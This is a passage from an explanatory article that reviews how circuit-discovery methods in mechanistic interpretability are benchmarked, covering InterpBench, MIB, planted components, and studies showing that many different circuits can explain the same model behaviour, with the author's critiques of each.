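1. Pick two inputs and a component of the Tracr model. Give both models the first input, but replace the component's activation, and that of its counterpart in the new network, with the value from the second input. Penalise the new network if its output differs from the Tracr model's.
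2. Pick a component of the new network that is outside the circuit and replace its activation in the same way. Penalise the network if its output is no longer the correct answer to the first input.
3. Run the new network without any swaps and penalise wrong answers.

The researchers trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. On test data, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in any of these models, and almost none in most of them. In networks trained with ordinary IIT, swapping some components outside the circuit had much larger effects.

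The SIIT models also behave more like ordinary ones. The researchers ran ACDC on each kind of model at a range of thresholds, removed the parts it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the SIIT models' results had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinarily trained networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models.

### Routes that strict training leaves open

The second training step forces components outside the circuit to have the same effect whatever the input, but that effect need not be zero. An outside component can write a constant vector that later layers depend on, and only zero ablation would reveal this. In half of the 16 models, zeroing some outside component changed more than 1% of outputs. In one model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, at least one outside component changed every output when zeroed.

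In the spam-detection model, the ablation method affected which component appeared to matter. Resampling the circuit component changed every output, but setting it to zero changed none. Zeroing a component outside the circuit changed up to 10% of outputs. A researcher who relied on zero ablation would therefore include the outside component in the circuit and leave out the circuit component. Gupta and colleagues accept that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

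Training can also fail to enforce the rule when components back each other up. In the 16 main models, training disturbed only one outside component at a time, so two that backed each other up would incur no penalty. For the 69 models added later, the researchers disturbed a random half of the outside components together to discourage backups.

Another reason for caution is that in some models the correct circuit would fail a faithfulness test. When the researchers replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their averages, the 14 models that choose between categories had accuracies between 63% and 100%. The "x" model, which outputs a number, gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct value, although 84% were within 0.25. One possible reason for the low scores is that changing so many activations at once puts the network into a state that never occurred in training.

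### How discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues knew the circuit in each model, so they could calculate AUROC scores against it instead of against a circuit found by another discovery method. The table compares ACDC with four alternatives on the 16 main models. The middle column is the probability that ACDC's score on a random model exceeds the other method's score on a random model, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

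| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, whole components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Researchers had been unable to tell whether ACDC or subnetwork probing on whole components was better on the published circuits, but ACDC was clearly better on these models. Its lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but tiny. Gupta and colleagues report using an unpaired test, but the p-values fit a paired one, which compares the methods model by model and can detect a small advantage if it is consistent.

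EAP's poor result may be due more to the benchmark than to the method. SIIT trains each network until it makes no errors, and the researchers found that the gradients in these networks were very small, which gives EAP little information. Language models do not predict every token perfectly, so their gradients may well be more informative.

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis because, they argue, a method that can't find circuits in its simple models won't give faithful results in the most advanced ones. That doesn't follow if the method fails because of something peculiar to the simple models.

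InterpBench also doesn't test for specialisation. Each model runs one algorithm, and the components outside the circuit do nothing that depends on the input, so a method can get a perfect score by separating working components from idle ones. In a language model, the harder job is to separate components that serve one task from those that serve many. Testing whether a method can do this requires a model that performs at least two tasks. Gupta and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting several circuits into each model.

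### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, tests methods on a model with a known circuit and on real language models. The real-model tests cover IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Nobody knows the true circuits in those four models, so MIB scores methods on faithfulness there.

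A single faithfulness score depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so MIB measures faithfulness at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole model. It then plots faithfulness against size and calculates two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, where the circuit matches the model. Lower is better.

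Suppose that, at every circuit size, one method finds circuits with a faithfulness of 0.5 and another finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5. Their CPRs are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second method scores three times as high. But both have a CMD of 0.5, because their circuits are equally far from the model's behaviour.

For the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues used SIIT to train a six-layer transformer with four heads per layer to implement a simplified IOI circuit. The table shows the AUROC on this model alongside the CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small.

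| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The two columns conflict in several places. Exact patching, which EAP is meant to approximate, has the best CMD but an AUROC well below chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. But too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5. The actual score is 0.28, so reversing the ranking would have scored 0.72, and something seems to push the true edges towards the bottom of the ranking.

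EAP with mean ablation has the second-highest AUROC in the table, but its CMD is about ten times that of EAP with resample ablation. MIB calculates CMD with resample ablation, which gives an advantage to methods that search with the same ablation, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. Miller and colleagues' objection applies here too, because part of the score reflects whether the search and the test used the same ablation. Information flow routes, which compares vectors and makes no interventions, matches EAP-IG with blended inputs on the known circuit but does far worse on GPT-2 small.

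These comparisons involve two different models, so the disagreement does not prove that faithfulness is a bad guide to the true circuit. The AUROCs also come from one small model, on which random scores got 0.44 when they should average 0.5, so a gap of a few hundredths may be noise. Still, EAP beat EAP-IG with blended inputs by 0.73 to 0.71 on this model, whereas it was clearly the worst of the five methods on InterpBench's 16 models. Results on one known circuit evidently don't carry over reliably to another, let alone to a large language model.

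Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. This gave a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its method matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several settings, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner.

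None of the entries has a score on the known circuit, so the competition shows progress on faithfulness but not on finding the right edges. A CPR of 2.43 also means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 small does, which is an odd thing to want from an explanation of that model.

MIB's second track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. The reference answer is only a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. The test replaces the supposed carry in one sum with the one from another. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so moving the second sum's carry into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

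Mueller and colleagues used a linear alignment map to look for a carry variable in Llama 3.1. The map appeared to find one in the middle layers when they used pairs of sums designed to differ in the carry, but it failed with random pairs. In the designed pairs, the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer, so those pairs could not distinguish the two, and the map had probably found the tens digit.

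More known circuits would help, but progress has been slow. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. The study trains a system on known circuits to locate circuits in unseen models. InterpBench had too few distinct model-task combinations for this, so the researchers built more with the same chain of RASP, Tracr and SIIT. The new cases cover a wider range of programs but have the same limits as other cases built with that chain.

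### Planted components

Researchers can also plant known components in a working model by changing chosen parts of it. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, trained a transformer with 16 attention heads to sort sequences of 32 tokens into four classes. The first three signal positions usually contained the token for the right class, and the model learned to read it there. Asiaee then copied the model and trained only three of the copy's heads on new data, in which the useful tokens had moved to three other positions. Asiaee froze the rest of the copy, so any difference between the two models must come from those three heads.

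To find the specialised components, Asiaee gave the original and retrained models the same input and copied head activations from the retrained model into the original. Recovery, the measure of success, is the share of the retrained model's improvement that the original gains from the copied activations.

Greedy patching adds one head at a time, always choosing the one that raises recovery most. Exhaustive patching tries all 560 sets of three heads. Single-patch ranking scores each head alone. The method that needs the least compute makes no interventions and picks the heads whose activations differ most between the two models.

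Asiaee compared the methods in three versions of the experiment. The first used the plain design, and the second added noise to the other heads. The third copied the planted heads into three decoys and scaled the decoys' outputs down to 5%, so that their activations changed a lot but had little effect. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the three heads each method chose and the three planted heads, averaged over five training runs.

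| Method | Plain | With noise | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Exhaustive patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Single-patch ranking | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Size of activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without decoys, measuring how much each head changed (activation size) identified the planted heads perfectly, and patching did slightly worse. With decoys, greedy patching found 13 of the 15 planted heads over the five runs, and activation size found 9. These counts can be worked out from the averages and their standard errors because two sets of three heads can overlap by only 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The difference is real but modest, and the decoys were designed to make the simpler method fail.

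Exhaustive patching did no better than greedy patching, so an incomplete search does not explain the misses. In two of the five runs with decoys, the set of heads that restored the most performance was not the planted set. This also happened once in the plain version. The frozen heads may explain it. Freezing their weights controls where a change begins, but their activations still depend on the planted heads' output, so copying the activation of a later head can carry over some of the planted heads' work.

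The patch was also incomplete because it acted before each head's output weights, which had changed too. As a result, even patching the best three heads recovered only 71% of the improvement in the plain version. In a simpler linear network without this complication, greedy patching found the planted components every time, while the overlap for activation size fell to 0.39 when decoys were present.

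The planted heads are a good test of localisation but a weaker test of whether heads are dedicated to a single behaviour. Asiaee knew that they carried the new behaviour, but they might also have been important for the old one. A test of specialisation would need to plant one behaviour in some heads and a second behaviour in others, then check whether a method distinguishes the two groups of heads.

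Asiaee then applied single-patch ranking to language models, where the correct components are not known in advance. He fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The score was the log-probability of the reference answer, including its end marker. The table shows the share of the improvement recovered by the five top-ranked of the 408 heads and MLP blocks, and the share that came from predicting the end marker.

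| Questions | Recovered by five components | Share of improvement from the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 62% |
| GSM8K | 34% | 6% |

On MMLU and PubMedQA, where most of the improvement consists of learning to stop, it looks highly concentrated in a few components. The fine-tuned model was still no better than guessing on MMLU, and it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the PubMedQA test questions, so the components that Asiaee found can't be described as containing general or biomedical knowledge. On GSM8K, where stopping accounts for little of the improvement, even 16 components recovered only 69% of it.

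Asiaee also checked specificity by measuring how much each patch changed the model's scores on the other two sets of questions. At the same level of recovery, components chosen by patching changed these scores less than components chosen by activation size or at random. This is evidence that patching finds more selective components. But the success on planted heads can't confirm that patching found the right components in the language models, because fine-tuning changed every weight in those models and only three heads in the small transformer.

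### Writing content into chosen weights

Injection tests apply planting to pretrained language models. In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia wrote a new piece of information into a small, chosen subset of a language model's weights and checked whether five localisation methods could find those weights. As with Asiaee's planted heads, the researchers knew where the change was because they had made it, but here the surrounding model also contained other knowledge from pretraining.

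All five methods found the right weights to some extent, and methods adapted from network pruning did well. The researchers ran a second test on text that the models had memorised during their original training. Nobody knows where a model stores such text, so they switched off the neurons that each method picked and measured how much of the passage the model could no longer reproduce. The two tests ranked the methods consistently, which is some evidence that methods that succeed on planted content also succeed on content a model learned in its original training.

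An injection test alone cannot establish specialisation, because the chosen weights already had other functions before the new information was added and may still have them. Memorised passages provided a more direct test, in which even the successful methods picked out neurons that were not specific to a single passage.

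## How many different circuits fit the same behaviour

A benchmark whose answer key lists one circuit counts any other circuit as a mistake, which is fair only if no other circuit explains the behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the possible explanations.

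### Counting explanations in a small network

The networks compute logic functions such as XOR, which is 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each network has two hidden layers of a few neurons. An explanation here consists of a combination of simple logic gates (the algorithm) and the neurons that carry out each gate (the location). Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways.

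- Circuit first: They ran each sub-network on its own, with everything else deleted, and kept those that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate so that the labels fitted its activations. Most circuit research on language models works in this order.
- Algorithm first: They wrote down formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. A match had to have perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, so swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always had to change the output as the formula predicts.

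In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 85 working sub-networks with an average of about 536 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas and found matches for both, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation.

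The circuit-first counts overstate the problem because a sub-network doesn't have to be minimal, so a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The algorithm-first search leaves out matches that a broader match already covers, but it still finds thousands.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model performs many tasks, which might leave fewer alternatives, but its much greater size might allow more. A larger network than the logic-gate one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

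### One circuit with 24 readings

Another XOR network in the paper had 59 working sub-networks, and one of these had 24 valid labellings. This sub-network has two neurons in the first hidden layer (N1 and N2), two in the second (N3 and N4) and an output. In one labelling, N1 is a NAND gate, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and N2 is a NOR gate, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. N3 is 0 only when N1 is 1 and N2 is 0, and N4 is 1 only then.

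| Inputs | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

N3 and N4 always have opposite values, so the output neuron might reverse N3 and ignore N4, or copy N4 and ignore N3. Both accounts fit every row, but they differ in which neuron affects the output.

N1 and N2 can also swap roles. N1's activation is below −0.003 when both inputs are 1, above 0.321 when both are 0, and in between when the inputs differ. N1 is therefore a NAND gate if a researcher counts it as "on" above −0.003, and a NOR gate if the cut-off is 0.321. N2 has three similar levels, so half of the 24 labellings make N1 the NAND gate and half make it the NOR gate.

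An intervention could help decide between N3 and N4. Suppose a researcher gives N3 its value from the inputs 0, 0 and N4 its value from the inputs 0, 1. Both are then 1, which never happens in normal operation. The output should be 0 if it reverses N3 and 1 if it copies N4. The circuit-first search accepts both accounts because its labels only have to fit combinations that occur in normal operation. But interventions do not remove all the ambiguity, since the algorithm-first search requires them and still finds many matches.

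### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Their method learns which edges to keep and sets all the others to zero. After it finds one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

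The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both favoured the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard overlap of 0.04), while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, and criticise answer-key benchmarks for assuming there is only one.

Their own figures suggest that the circuits have more in common than the overlap implies. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The remaining circuit therefore can't simply take over, either because some of the shared edges are essential or because the rest of the network interferes once the other circuit is removed.

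Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. But those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name on more than 90% of prompts.

Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. An attention head has separate inputs that determine where it attends and what it passes on. This circuit supplies only the second, so the head has to treat all the words alike. It can probably do little more than register that one name appears twice. That is often enough to produce the right name, but it is much cruder than the three-stage mechanism that Kevin Wang's team described.

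Choosing the right name is therefore an easy test, and a stricter one leaves fewer alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with edge pruning. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Every subset of a group of neurons

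Interpretability demonstrations often involve a group of neurons that changes a model's answer. In a 2026 example from the interpretability company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 specific neurons makes it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers does not.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz asks how many neurons such a group needs. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in smaller models rather than testing Goodfire's neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, which is few enough to test every one.

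The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from a question about only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer "flips" if the model then ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

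| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | Flipped answers with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer.

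Alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first-step answer. Non-overlapping subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of 13 at higher margins. This pattern is only suggestive and needs further testing, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and the margins differ between models and questions.

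Much of the pattern may arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose the 12 neurons together reduce the margin by 9. If their effects add up, we could then split them into two halves that each reduce it by about 4.5. Either half flips an answer with a margin of 3, but only the full group flips one with a margin of 6. The effects in these models did roughly add up, with a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explaining about 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Two non-overlapping subsets that each flip an answer are therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms, because they may just be two parts of a large collection of small contributions.

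The neurons were partly specific to their question. The subsets kept almost the same ranking when the question was rephrased. On other two-step questions, the same neurons reduced the margin by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. But activations from an unrelated question also reduced the original margin by 85% to 92%. About half of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

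### When zero ablation and resampling disagree

Yavuz's other experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

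When Yavuz replaced the same activations with their values from other capital-city questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. A typical activation was 2.53, and the typical difference from the neuron's average on the other questions was only 0.12. The model therefore relies on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which only zero ablation removes, but the signal does not indicate which capital is correct.

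In the two-step experiment, a group chosen by zero ablation behaved differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the group's values with those from other questions did about as much damage as replacing them with zeros.

Yavuz's results apply only to the selected neurons. The selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. The interventions also changed only the last token of the prompt, and Yavuz compared each group with only one random group.

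### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

Researchers may also get different circuits because they make different choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: the quantity the search optimises, the type of ablation, the kind of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt template and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis.

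The plan had 18,480 combinations. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold for their metric. Combinations that used the comprehensiveness metric almost always did so, and they make up 52% of the 7,561 although they were a quarter of the plan.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine statements about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale's main measure, the flip rate, is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If six of ten analyses place the behaviour in early layers and four place it in late ones, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%.

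The flip rate for GPT-2 small was 73.2%, close to the maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement, that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that it is sparse and mainly in late layers, accounted for 28.5%. Using the same metric in every analysis reduced the flip rate to 59.4%. Standardising any other single choice left it above 70%.

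The circuits themselves had a median overlap of 4%, but much of the low overlap is due to differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one of 10,000. Mahale's counts for each size imply that one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs. The overlap in those pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one.

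Circuit size also affects the statements. When Mahale left the spread out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This average includes the 2,692 analyses that produced circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which all led to the same statement. Without them, the rate is about 45%.

### Why the comparison with random circuits misleads

Mahale also drew random circuits with the same mix of sizes. Their statements had a flip rate of 67.7%, compared with 73.2% for the discovered circuits. The figures for individual sizes show why it would be misleading to conclude that circuit discovery is less consistent than choosing edges at random.

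| Edges in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, so every such circuit leads to the same statement. This lowers the average flip rate for random circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The discovered circuits therefore carry information, but different analyses still often lead to different conclusions.

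### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV). Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Circuit discovery is an obvious way to support a statement about how a model works, though the Act doesn't require it.

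Mahale argues that such a statement has little value as evidence if a second competent analyst, using the same tools on the same system, would file a contradictory one. He proposes that providers list the analysis choices they consider defensible, run them all, and file a statement only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of them produce it, depending on the regulator's tolerance. The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41.1%, below all three thresholds. Even the simplest statement for affected people, which has only two versions, reached 73%.

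The rule spares a regulator from deciding which analysis is correct, but it would reward vague statements. Every circuit with 5,000 or more edges led to the same statement, which would pass easily, but random circuits of that size also led to a single statement. A provider could therefore satisfy the rule by filing circuits so large that they reveal nothing about the model. The rule would also need to require that the circuits agree more than random circuits of the same size do, and that random circuits of that size can disagree at all.

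Mahale studied one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m has a registered plan but no results yet.

### Whether the circuits are interchangeable

The flip rate would matter less if all these circuits computed the same thing, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' account of phantom specialisation. Mahale rejects this possibility because the circuits tend to succeed on different prompts. The evidence is a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two circuits for chance:

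kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two circuits each get 90% of prompts right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 of the 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.5. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so knowing that one circuit gets a prompt right barely helps predict whether another will.

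The two studies differ in most respects.

| | Word-frequency study (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Analysis-choice study (Mahale) |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying words | GPT-2 small, indirect objects |
| What varied | How common the words were | Seven analysis choices |
| Quality of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models | Average accuracy from 51% to 95%, depending on size |
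| Measure of function | Accuracy on other word frequencies | Agreement prompt by prompt, corrected for chance |
| Result | Edges outside the core help other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own | Kappa of 0.015 |

The low kappa is partly due to poor circuits. The smallest ones got only 51% of prompts right, about what random guessing between the two names would give, and random guesses agree only by chance. But kappa was also below 0.05 for the larger and more accurate circuits, so poor accuracy can't fully explain it. The circuits may also have been scored on different prompts, since the random seed determines which prompts an analysis samples. In that case, kappa would be near zero regardless of what the circuits computed.

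Kappa might well be low in the word-frequency study too. In the four larger Pythia models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% across models, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92%. Circuits that transfer almost perfectly may therefore still fail on different prompts. This could happen if they share a mechanism but each lacks a few minor edges that matter only for certain prompts.

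The two studies varied different things and measured function in different ways, so their results do not conflict as they stand. To find a conflict, someone would have to test equally faithful circuits from both kinds of variation on the same prompts with the same ablation. Mahale's kappa does not refute phantom specialisation, and the transfer results don't show that every defensible analysis would find an interchangeable circuit.

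### Stricter criteria, distributions or practical use

When several circuits are valid, one option is to set stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing more from causal abstraction, so that an explanation has to account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. Choosing the smallest circuit is not enough, because they found that sparsity did not single out one explanation even in their small networks. In the indirect-object results, requiring circuits to match the model's full output made them more alike, which supports stricter criteria up to a point. But the circuits still differed a lot, with an overlap of 0.34, and a unique answer may not exist. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

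Another approach is to report a range of circuits and how much they vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts used to find EAP-IG circuits for three tasks in three models. The circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, so some of this variation comes from the model. Plain EAP added more noise, often making the variation larger than the average effect.

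They point out that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. They provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

*CIRCUS* (2026) does the same for analysis choices by counting how often each edge appears across a set of configurations and sorting the edges into core, contingent and noise. Repeated searches can also produce a better circuit. In the word-copying experiment, keeping only edges that appeared in most searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

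Counting how often each edge appears across circuits can hide redundancy. If every search keeps one of two interchangeable edges, each may appear in only half the circuits and look optional, even though every circuit needs one of them. A report would also need to record which edges can replace each other.

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what it lets them predict or control, instead of looking for a single right circuit. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the model. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such an explanation can still predict and change the model's behaviour. On this view, someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability needs a circuit they can delete to end that ability while leaving the others intact, even if deleting a different circuit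 would also work.

This standard suits engineering better than it suits claims about what a component is for. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment gave reliable control over the model's confidence, even on new questions, but calling them "capital-city neurons" would have been wrong about what they contribute.
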